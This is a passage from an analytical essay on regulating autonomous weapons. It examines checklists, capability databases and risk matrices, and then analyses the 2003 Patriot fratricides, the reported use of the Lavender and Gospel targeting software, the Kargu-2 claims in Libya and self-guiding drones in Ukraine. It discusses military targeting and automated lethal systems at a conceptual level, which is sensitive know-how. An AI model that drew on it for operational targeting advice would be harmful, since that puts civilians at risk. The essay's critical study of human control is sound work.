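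However, testers cannot yet use the clause about red crosses, because it does not specify the distance, the weather or the success rate. A seeker that recognises a clean emblem at 50 metres on a sunny day arguably complies, even if it misses a muddy one at dusk. Someone has to specify these conditions, and in doing so decides how much risk to ambulances is acceptable.

Commanders would use the same list before a mission, with advice from a military lawyer. Suppose a crew wants to send the munition over the road for 40 minutes to attack any air-defence vehicle of a certain model. The lawyer might pick out four questions. The answers here are invented.

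| Question | Answer | What the commander does |
|---|---|---|
| Can the munition report a malfunction? | Only while the radio link works | Accepts the risk because the flight is short |
| If the link fails, can the crew bar it from attacking targets that no operator has selected? | Yes | Switches this setting on, although jamming could then end the mission |
| Can it detect people near a target? | No | Limits the search to a stretch without houses |
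| Can it keep a log for later analysis? | No, the strike destroys it | Sends a second drone to film the strike |

Stumborg and colleagues present their questions as things to consider, not requirements for every system, and acknowledge that demanding logs from disposable machines may be impossible. A bad answer does not prevent the mission, since the commander can reduce the risk, accept it or leave the weapon unused. Developers face a similar choice, and any risk they lack the money to fix passes to the commander.

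It is unclear whether the Pentagon adopted any of this. The researchers recommended revising the doctrine for military lawyers and creating an official version of the list, which would be public except for questions that revealed weaknesses in American forces. But their Navy sponsors were free to reject the recommendations, and the study does not bind the Department of Defense. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-Making*, a notice about the study, mentions that Stumborg had described the project at a meeting sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Officials therefore had a chance to hear about it, but that does not show that they adopted the recommendations.

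### A database of capabilities

Conn et al. would organise the information by capability. They wrote their 2025 note for a series linked to a military AI commission that the Dutch government launched. They argue that governments cannot meaningfully regulate autonomous weapons as a class. People usually classify weapons by munition (nuclear or conventional), delivery system (a bullet from a gun or a bomb from a plane) or purpose (such as shooting down aircraft). Autonomy cuts across these categories because engineers can add autonomous functions to virtually any weapon.

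The observation is correct, but the conclusion seems too strong. States have already banned anti-personnel mines, which Conn et al. themselves list among the regulated classes. The mine treaty defines these weapons partly by function, as mines set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. "Select and engage" is also a definition by function. *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* (2021) reports that supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons cite the mine treaty as a precedent because the lack of human control over mines helped to motivate it.

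A better argument for their approach is that a rule about autonomous weapons can miss other dangerous systems, such as software that recommends targets to a person. They propose a public international database with four fields for each capability: a description, its intended uses, the programming techniques behind it, and its known risks. The developer of each military system would also keep a fuller eleven-field record, which would probably be confidential or secret.

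Facial recognition is the worked example. The public entry lists uses such as locating targets, watching for threats and identifying friendly soldiers. Its listed risks include a weapon that fires only after confirming a particular person's identity, a loitering munition that finds a wanted person in a public place, and a weapon that attacks everyone with a certain characteristic, such as wearing glasses. Much the same software might support all of these, so a regulator would learn very little from the capability's name alone.

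The first four fields of the system record adapt the public entry to one weapon. The other seven cover the weapon's parts and its stages from design to use.

| Field | Part of the facial-recognition entry |
|---|---|
| Internal components | Sensors such as cameras and radar; whether recognition is automatic or only advises a person |
| External components | Cloud storage, computing infrastructure and networked sensors |
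| Design and research | Is there a need to target people instead of facilities? Does the data represent different people accurately? |
| Procurement and manufacturing | Have changes to the requirements created vulnerabilities? |
| Testing | Can the system tell that someone is wounded or surrendering? What does a recognition rate of 96% mean? |
| Training | How much does the software's result influence the decision to fire? |
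| Deployment | Has the situation changed since a person decided on the attack? |

The question about 96% is a good one because a buyer who sees only that figure can't tell whether the weapon's matches would be usually right or almost always wrong. Suppose it means that the software accepts the wanted person 96% of the time and correctly rejects anyone else 96% of the time. In a market with 1,000 people, one of them wanted, it would wrongly flag about 40 others, and only about 2% of its matches would be correct. In a car with five people, one of them wanted, about 86% of its matches would be correct.

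### A matrix borrowed from climate risk

*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, provides a way to set a maximum level of risk for a weapon, which neither CNA's list nor the database does. It adapts a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research.

The damage from a flood depends on the amount of water, but also on who lives in the valley, how solid their houses are, and whether anyone warns them. Blanchard and colleagues break down the risk from a weapon in the same way:

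- Hazard is what could cause harm, including the weapon's payload, range, autonomy and possible malfunctions.
- Exposure is who and what is within reach, such as civilians, friendly troops and power stations.
- Vulnerability is how badly they could suffer. Civilians who cannot leave the area or who depend on medical devices are more vulnerable.
- Response is what could reduce the harm, such as remote shutdown, a limit on flight time or an outside audit.

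These factors can trigger one another. A malfunction, for example, may lead to a series of unintended attacks. Wider conditions also matter, such as political pressure to field a weapon before testing it properly.

An assessor uses all this to estimate the severity of the harm and its probability, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The matrix then gives one of four risk levels.

| Severity | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
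|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The assessor also grades the evidence as strong, medium or weak. A targeting error with an estimated likelihood of 0–0.2 may count the same as an event at 0.2–0.4 if the evidence for that estimate is weak.

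This avoids some of the odd results of adding up scores, such as the piloted fighter that outscored Harpy in the German index. In the matrix, speed matters only if it makes harm more severe or more likely. The same munition can be a high risk over a town and a negligible one over an empty sea, whereas its MARA score was the same everywhere. A radio link that lets someone stop an attack can lower the risk.

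*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) describes a matrix of probability and severity that the US military already uses. The military's safety standard also grades software by how much control it has, up to autonomous control. Weapons engineers would therefore find the proposal fairly familiar, although it is meant for international regulation.

The boundaries are harder to defend. The matrix rates a 15% chance of major harm as low, but a 65% chance of light harm as high. If major harm means destroying a hospital, few people would call a 15% chance low. The rating also depends on whether the assessor counts each attack or the whole campaign as one event. If each attack carries an independent 15% risk, ten attacks carry an 80% risk that at least one goes wrong, which makes the campaign's risk extreme. The paper also mislabels the likelihood scale as a percentage, and at one point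 writes the lowest band as "0 - 0.20%", which would be a hundred times smaller than 0–0.2.

Blanchard and colleagues call the matrix an initial framework and acknowledge that other researchers have criticised such tools. They also acknowledge that assessors choose the values subjectively, so two regulators could rate the same weapon differently. Their main remedy is to grade the evidence, which would make the reasons for a disagreement easier to see, but regulators could still disagree about how strong the evidence is.

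### Completing a list without thinking

An officer who spent 30 seconds on each of CNA's questions would need almost five hours. Stumborg and colleagues agree that nobody could use every question every time, and they expect users to select the relevant ones. But selecting them takes most of the judgment, and an officer with only ten minutes may simply reuse the selection from the previous mission.

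The researchers compare the list to a pilot's pre-flight checklist. A pilot can read a fuel gauge, but no instrument shows whether repeated use of a weapon will numb its operator to killing, or whether a system affects the "dictates of public conscience". Both questions are on the list, even though they meant to remove anything that nobody could measure or test.

Their plan for defining "traceable", one of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, shows how a mechanical approach can go wrong. They suggest that an engineer could call a system traceable after answering "yes" to all 53 questions about pre-operational audit logs. But "yes" is the bad answer to at least seven of them, including whether the buyer used waivers to get around safety rules and whether the system contains open-source code of suspect origin. Taken literally, the test would fail a system whose developers had followed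 every safety rule. The researchers did say that in practice only some of the 53 questions would be essential. Rewording the seven would fix the problem, but an official who simply worked down the list might not notice it.

A possible defence of checklists is that the answers matter less than the discussion they start. *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* takes this view of its own tool, which has 29 criteria, or 37 if a machine's primary function is to cause harm, and was tried on four existing robots in 2020. The tool was not meant to produce straightforward answers to ethical questions, but mainly to get people to discuss the risks and change designs accordingly. That is a sensible use of a checklist, but a completed form then shows a buyer or an ally only that somebody filled it in, not how good the discussion was.

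### Combinations and secret records

A checklist that lists capabilities separately can lead its users to miss what those capabilities do together. Conn et al. observe that a drone with facial recognition and sophisticated navigation might help a state find a terrorist or help a dictator terrorise citizens. A system with ten capabilities has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so no developer could examine every combination in detail.

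They partly anticipate this problem. Their system record includes a field for risks that arise when developers combine capabilities, and questions about interactions during design and testing. But that record would probably be secret, so an outsider could look up facial recognition and navigation in the public database and still not know which drones have both. Blanchard and colleagues also allow for risks that compound one another, but the assessor still has to reduce them to one severity and one likelihood, usually without data on how often the combination fails.

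CNA's proposal has a similar gap between public questions and private answers. Stumborg and colleagues argue that publishing the list would let companies, academics and the public improve it, and would increase trust in the armed forces. They expect most questions to be harmless until someone connects them to a particular operation. That is probably true, but a neighbouring country would want to check the answers about a particular weapon.

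Conn et al. take aviation as their model. After a mid-air collision, investigators look at the aircraft's whole life, from design to use, to find what failed and who was responsible. If an army makes a mistake with a secret weapon, it might also control the record and the investigation. The note encourages developers and governments to report new capabilities and risks to the public database, but does not require them to. Blanchard and colleagues accept that any international limit would need separate arrangements for monitoring and verification, and they doubt that countries' reviews of their own new weapons are currently suitable for this.

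### Deciding how much risk to accept

Even a perfect assessment would not settle whether to use a weapon. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues generally that asking "How safe is safe enough?" first requires a socially accepted trade-off between risk and benefit.

Blanchard and colleagues suggest weighing the harm to a legal or moral principle against the military interest in using the weapon. They use a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

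*W* = (*I* × *a*) ÷ (*C* × *b*)

Here *I* is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, and *C* is how important the military interest is in this case. The weights *a* and *b* are the general importance of the principle and the interest. A higher result favours protecting the principle. Suppose *a* and *b* are equal and everyone rates the interference at 4. A humanitarian organisation that rates the military interest at 2 gets 2, while a defence ministry that rates it at 8 gets 0.5. The formula shows that they disagree about the military interest, but it can't determine which of them is right.

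Blanchard and colleagues don't assign numbers, because there is no consensus on them and any choice could seem arbitrary. They want a forum that includes armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to decide how much risk is tolerable, but admit that it is hard to define a global community that could do this legitimately. The CCW is probably the nearest existing forum, but its consensus rule would let a government that tolerates more risk than the others block a stricter limit.

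In CNA's scheme, programme managers and commanders make these decisions. They know the weapon and the mission, but a commander who accepts a risk also wants to destroy the target, and nearby civilians may be the ones harmed. Requiring a more senior person to approve larger risks would be one safeguard. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) raises this possibility for autonomous systems generally, but its templates exclude systems that can fight.

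### Lists without an autonomy threshold

CNA asks whether there is an accepted degree of autonomy beyond which a system becomes a lethal autonomous weapon and "a human no longer selects the target", but the study does not answer the question. CNA also asks whether a system that might meet the Pentagon's definition has undergone the senior review, so its list uses the American threshold instead of setting its own.

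Stumborg and colleagues deliberately set no threshold. They did not choose between "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control" because nobody can measure "appropriate" or "meaningful". They also argued that developers and commanders could start using the list while diplomats continued to debate definitions, which is a strong practical argument after more than a decade of talks at the CCW. A list without a threshold can also cover a system that would fall below one, such as an unarmed drone that passes targets to a munition.

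But a checklist does not rule out any weapon unless someone adds firm limits. A commander could learn that a munition cannot detect civilians, report a fault or obey a recall, accept all three risks, and still launch it within the procedure. In a pre-flight check, by contrast, some answers keep the aircraft on the ground. The Pentagon could make a few of CNA's questions binding in the same way, for example by forbidding the launch of any munition without an expiry time. Together these conditions would form a threshold, and the Pentagon would need to defend each one.

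A checklist also needs a rule about which machines it applies to. The tool in *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice* covers only machines that can sense, compute, act and communicate. This would exclude a simple landmine, which cannot compute or communicate. An assessor rates each machine that qualifies as low, medium or high on five features, including independence from human control and the capacity to learn. One high rating triggers the full assessment, and a machine with five low ratings is exempt.

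The checklist's lack of a threshold matters most when governments make promises to each other. Two governments could answer all 565 questions about the same munition in good faith and still accept different risks. One might then use it in a city while the other kept it in storage, and neither would have broken a promise to complete the checklist. If both had promised not to use such munitions in cities, a single well-documented strike could show that one of them had broken that promise.

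## Patriot and targeting software

CNA's list includes the question of whether operators will lose the skills they need to take over from a machine. The US Army had already run into this problem in 2003, when its Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq and killed three people. Patriot crews and the officers above them could decide whether to fire. Armies now also use software that recommends targets for a person to approve. Most capability lists put a system below the autonomy threshold if a person decides whether to attack, however little that person knows about the target.

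### Patriot's two modes

Patriot's software tracks objects by radar, classifies each one as an aircraft or a type of missile, and displays it as a symbol on a screen. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Switching to automatic mode therefore moves the operator from in the loop to on the loop, and takes Patriot across the American threshold.

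Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed this guidance after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, contrast the official claim that Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel with a congressional report that put its success rate below 9%.

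### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the first incident. Shortly before three in the morning local time on 23 March 2003, two Tornado jets were returning to a base in Kuwait, and the second had begun its descent. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the second Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

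The crew had followed their rules, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models used worldwide, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The criteria also included failure to answer an IFF query, so the query gave the crew no independent check on the classification. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning.

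The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power could not have answered that query either. A fuller picture of the air traffic would probably have helped more, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew were cut off from headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself.

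The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been correct.

Accounts of Patriot's operating mode differ. Bode and Watts say that American forces used it in automatic mode during the war, while the Ministry of Defence says that a crew decided to engage and launched the missile. On the ministry's account, a human was in the loop, and the weapon was semi-autonomous by the American definition.

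### The F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, units left the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's investigation. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also concluded that the jet was a missile, aimed at the battery itself. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

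Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker then searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

Patriot's classification depends on which account is used. In Central Command's version, people decided to attack, so Patriot was below the American threshold. Hawley's version puts it above the threshold, because the machine selected and engaged a target without anyone ordering an attack. His version also shows how a safeguard can fail. Putting the launchers on standby added a human decision, but it also gave a routine order to get ready the effect of an order to fire.

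Agreement among the three stations was weaker evidence than it seemed. If each had an independent 1% chance of making this mistake, all three would make it once in a million times. But if a common cause such as interference or a software weakness had misled them, three reports would be little better evidence than one.

### Why crews trusted the screen

Seven years before its report against levels of autonomy, the Defense Science Board (2005) investigated Patriot's performance in the war. It counted 9 engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights per engagement. It described the operating protocol as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

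Even an accurate classifier can be dangerous when friendly flights far outnumber missiles. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would raise about two false alarms over 41,000 flights. With nine real missiles, that makes eleven alarms, 18% of them false. This matches the record of the American batteries, which engaged nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. The calculation is simplified, because Patriot also displayed tracks that no real object had caused. But a crew could see the software classify thousands of aircraft correctly and still be wrong to trust it when it reported a missile.

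The Army had also made its crews less able to question the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. Bode and Watts cite an account in which a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire at the Tornado.

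Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that this information was never included in operator training. The Army's board of inquiry criticized the training as rote drills and judged the system too lethal for crews with so little preparation.

### The argument that control has become nominal

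Bode and Watts think Patriot is typical of air-defence systems, which SIPRI found in use in at least 89 countries. They catalogued 28 such systems and studied four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that human control over these weapons has become "meaningless" in two senses. Operators can't deliberate, because the machine is too fast and complex. And as engineers automated one task after another, the operator's role shrank to little more than a veto.

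The operator's remaining job is small but extremely hard to do well. The operator watches a machine that is nearly always right and must notice within seconds when it is wrong, without having done the work that led to its conclusion. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before lethal fire by ballistic missile defences, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley says that in practice it can mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

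Bode and Watts also worry that if armies treat this as normal supervision, a treaty that requires human control could end up approving it. Diplomats usually regard air-defence systems as unproblematic.

Their evidence comes from disasters, which show that control can be nominal but not how often it is. The four cases also don't all point to too much trust in automation. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its instruments displayed the airliner's flight correctly and the crew disregarded them. In January 2020 an Iranian crew with a Tor missile system, unable to reach their superiors, shot down a Ukrainian airliner after about ten seconds. Bode and Watts think the Tor was probably in manual mode. If so, a lack of time and information was enough to cause a poor decision without automatic firing. This supports the claim that a human decision to fire does not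 establish control, though it weakens the claim that automation is the cause.

### Training, interfaces and rules

The usual reply is that Patriot's crews failed because the Army had prepared them badly, and that the Army can correct this. Hawley partly agrees. He doesn't oppose highly automated air defence, and thinks a mass missile attack would overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the software, practise on difficult cases, and help test a system before its design is fixed. Air traffic controllers and the crews of nuclear submarines manage comparable risks with few accidents.

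The U.S. Army's December 2004 statement, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, lists changes including satellite radios for battalion command posts and better software for identifying aircraft. The Army also began training operators on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them to question the software's classifications. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not substantially longer, that soldiers moved on before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

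This is only weak evidence that training can't work, because the Army never fully tried what Hawley recommended. But other research also suggests that training has limits. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found in a 2010 review that training and instructions to check a machine's advice do not reliably prevent people from relying on it too much, and that the problem affects teams as well as individuals. Hawley himself says it is, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

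A better interface could make checking easier. A demonstrator for the Future Combat Air System, a planned European network of aircraft and drones, marks a vehicle on an aerial picture and gives an 83% probability that it is a Russian air-defence vehicle. It also highlights the radar and the gun that support this identification, and the operator can click for more detail. But examining this evidence for every vehicle takes time and gives up much of the speed that justified the software. If operators skip the evidence, they must rely on the probability alone.

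Rules can restore control over a weapon, but they can also make it less effective. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without permission, even in self-defence. This moved the decision to fire outside the crew and the machine, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. Hawley says the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the effect of the delay was never tested.

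### Targeting software in Gaza and later

Software can do much of the target selection without controlling a weapon. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* observes that armed forces seem to be using more AI in targeting decisions, whereas the debate first focused on weapons that attack by themselves.

Israel's armed forces use a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other sites for attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machinery produced 100 in a day.

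The most serious allegations concern Lavender, a system that reportedly rates how likely individuals are to be militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that the army relied on it heavily after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, and the main check was reportedly whether the target was a man.

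At 20 seconds per name, one analyst could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At an hour per name, the review would take almost 18 years. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking a target's sex would catch a mistake only if the target was a woman.

The Israel Defense Forces replied that they do not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. They described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and military directives.

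These versions conflict less than they seem to. A database that cross-references intelligence can still produce a ranked list of people, and a rule requiring independent checks does not show how thoroughly they were done. But the officers were anonymous and may each have seen only part of the process, and 20 seconds is one person's estimate of his own work. The army's records of when analysts opened and approved each file would settle much of the dispute.

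American forces have also used such software. Schuyler Moore of US Central Command told Bloomberg in February 2024 that image-recognition programs had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that a person checked every step that involved AI. The same year, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that an Army corps was aiming to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and that in exercises about 20 people with the new software could match a cell that had once needed about 2,000. If 20 people divided 1,000 decisions equally, each would make 50 an hour, or one every 72 seconds. The Patriot crew had less time than that when the Tornado appeared on their screen, but they did not have to make 49 more decisions within the hour. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates AI that initiates actions while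 people monitor it, which could put more officers in this position.

### Time, workload, trust and rules

A list of machine abilities would miss most of what went wrong in these cases.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Lavender, as the officers described it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About a minute for the Tornado | About 20 seconds for each person |
| Workload | Long quiet periods, then a sudden alarm | Dozens of people a day |
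| Trust | Training taught crews to trust the system | A sample check led the army to rely on the output |
| Rules | Crews could fire in self-defence at anything that met the criteria | Officers did not have to examine the original intelligence |

An army can change any of these without altering the software. On MARA's scale for human control, a weapon that recognises, chooses and prioritises targets but leaves the attack to a person scores 7, whether that person has a second or a day to decide. Roff's code for engaging a target and the American definition don't account for this time either. CNA's checklist includes operators' skills and training but sets no minimum for either.

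### Measuring people and machines together

Several researchers would judge the operator and the machine as a team. Bode and Watts propose three conditions for meaningful control, in addition to the ability to stop an attack. Operators must understand how the machine chooses targets and where it tends to fail. They must also know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's conclusions, for example by consulting an independent source of information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado arguably met none of these conditions. Bode and Watts want them in international law, but the second requires "sufficient" understanding, and governments could easily disagree about how much that is.

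Hawley uses the more practical standard of whether the soldiers or the software really make the firing decision. He does not count uncritical acceptance of the machine's advice as effective control. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot training to include confusing scenarios with unannounced surprises. An army could test for effective control by planting errors in such scenarios and counting how often crews catch them.

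Suppose an exercise contains 80 real missiles and 20 friendly aircraft that the software mislabels as missiles. Crew A fires at all the real missiles but rejects only 2 of the false labels. Crew B rejects 16 of the false labels but lets 8 real missiles through. Crew B exercises more control over the machine. Whether it defends people better depends on what the missiles carry and what they would hit, so a crew could earn a higher score for "control" by being too suspicious.

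Such tests have other problems. A crew that expects planted errors will be more alert than one in its fourth uneventful week. The general who requested Hawley's study described the real job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley warns that simulators rarely prepare people for the extreme situations in which their intervention matters most. The result would also apply only to the crew and software version tested, and would no longer hold when either changed. A commander could still use it, but it would be difficult to write into a treaty.

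In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "meaningful human control" with a standard based on command, because they think the former assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them in detail. In what Western armies call mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve that outcome. They want to apply this to machines as they move from being tools to something closer to teammates. This would suit a swarm or a long-range munition, whose commander can't approve each step.

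Mission command requires mutual trust, a shared understanding of the problem, and initiative within the commander's intent, and machines may not have these qualities. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. The standard also has the same difficulty as Britain's old definition, because someone has to judge whether a machine has understood an intention. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, the officer at the command centre intended only to prepare. A human subordinate might have asked what he meant, but Patriot fired as soon as a launcher was ready.

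## Kargu-2 in Libya and self-guiding drones in Ukraine

Accounts still differ on whether anyone ordered the second Patriot launch in 2003, even though the US Army could question its own crews. There is much less evidence for the best-known claim that a machine has hunted people on its own, which comes from a few sentences in a UN report on the civil war in Libya.

### What the UN Panel reported

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) investigated breaches of an arms embargo, and much of its 548-page report concerns ships, cargo flights and weapons deliveries. A short passage describes how Turkish equipment changed the war. On 27 March 2020, Libya's UN-backed government announced an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces, which had been attacking Tripoli. According to the Panel, Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were then "hunted down and remotely engaged" by combat drones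 or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other loitering munitions.

The Turkish state-owned company STM makes the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone that dives on its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself using its camera. The Panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

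### What it did not establish

The passage gives no date, place or target for any attack by a Kargu-2. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a larger, remotely piloted drone hit a particular convoy. The sentence about programming describes how the weapons were set up, but doesn't establish that any of them attacked without a radio link.

It is also unclear what the programming allowed. Without a link to its operator, a drone can fly to fixed coordinates, finish a dive on a vehicle the operator has marked, or search an area and choose its own target. Only the last would clearly make it an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The Panel's word "find" suggests searching, but the Panel doesn't describe the software or its settings.

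The report also does not establish that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) noted that deaths were implied but unclear. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from West Point, also notes that the Panel does not say for certain that such systems killed people. Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "significant casualties". James Vincent of The Verge, in an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took it to refer to Haftar's forces, but in the Panel's text it refers to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems.

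The Panel lists sources for the passage as a whole, including confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two published studies and social media commentary, but it doesn't indicate which of them supports the sentence about programming. It also had little reason to investigate further, because sending the drones to Libya would have breached the embargo whichever mode their crews used. Turkey had not given the Panel detailed answers about arms shipments.

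Experts disagreed about the passage. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, told Vincent that it "heavily implies" an attack by drones that recognised targets with machine learning. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could have operated autonomously but that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that the fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon. McDonald's reading seems closer to what the Panel wrote.

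### The maker's answer

STM denied the claim. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike, according to EurAsian Times, which cites Nikkei Asia. İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the allegation, saying in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the Turkish armed forces have an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order.

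Both men had an interest in denying it, and their answers leave some of the same questions open. An operator can cancel an attack only while the link to the weapon works, but the Panel described weapons that needed no link. It is also unclear whether pressing the button approves an attack on one particular vehicle or starts a search for targets.

STM had also advertised more capabilities than its chief executive described. KPBS (2021) reported that crews could operate the drone autonomously or manually. In its marketing material, which Vincent quotes, STM says the drone uses machine learning against "stationary or mobile targets (i.e. vehicle, person etc.)".

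In 2026, STM announced that 20 Kargu drones had achieved the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" with live ammunition at EFES-2026, a Turkish military exercise. This is a good reason not to classify a weapon by its maker's description, since STM had stressed the human operator when it faced an accusation in 2021 but stressed autonomy when promoting the drone. The 2021 denial may still have been true, because STM had six years after the Libyan offensive to improve the software. The announcement also doesn't establish whether people had assigned the targets beforehand.

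### Terminal guidance

There is far more evidence from Ukraine, although much of it comes from people who make or use the drones. Soldiers and companies there most often describe terminal guidance, a form of autonomy that keeps a drone on a target an operator has chosen.

The operator flies the drone by video, finds a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Onboard software records what the vehicle looks like, searches for it in each new camera image, and steers the drone to follow it. If the link to the operator then fails, the drone completes the attack.

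Russian jamming is the main reason for losing the link, but the drone's own movements can also break it. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, gives the example of the Hornet, a mid-range attack drone. It communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can interrupt the signal, so the operator may lose contact just as the drone attacks (Dnes.bg, *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian summary of his interview with Business Insider).

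Companies also sell the technology separately. The Fourth Law makes a module, TFL-1, that other manufacturers can fit to their drones. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Ukraine had such systems on thousands of drones and that Russia was deploying similar ones, according to УНІАН's *Має банк памʼяті*.

A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters about a hit at 20 km that he thought would have been impossible without the software. He said the drone adjusts to the target by itself if he places a point "2–3 kilometres from the target". He could mean that he marks a vehicle from that distance, which would be terminal guidance. He could also mean that he marks a place a few kilometres from the vehicle and lets the drone find the vehicle. In that case the software is choosing the target, at least when more than one vehicle is nearby.

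### Drones that look for targets

The strongest claims about automatic search also involve the Hornet. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes its maker, Perennial Autonomy, as a military startup founded by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence intelligence company Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a general area more than 100 miles away, and that AI then directs them onto Russian military targets "as they find them". He said the software had been trained on thousands of hours of combat footage (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*).

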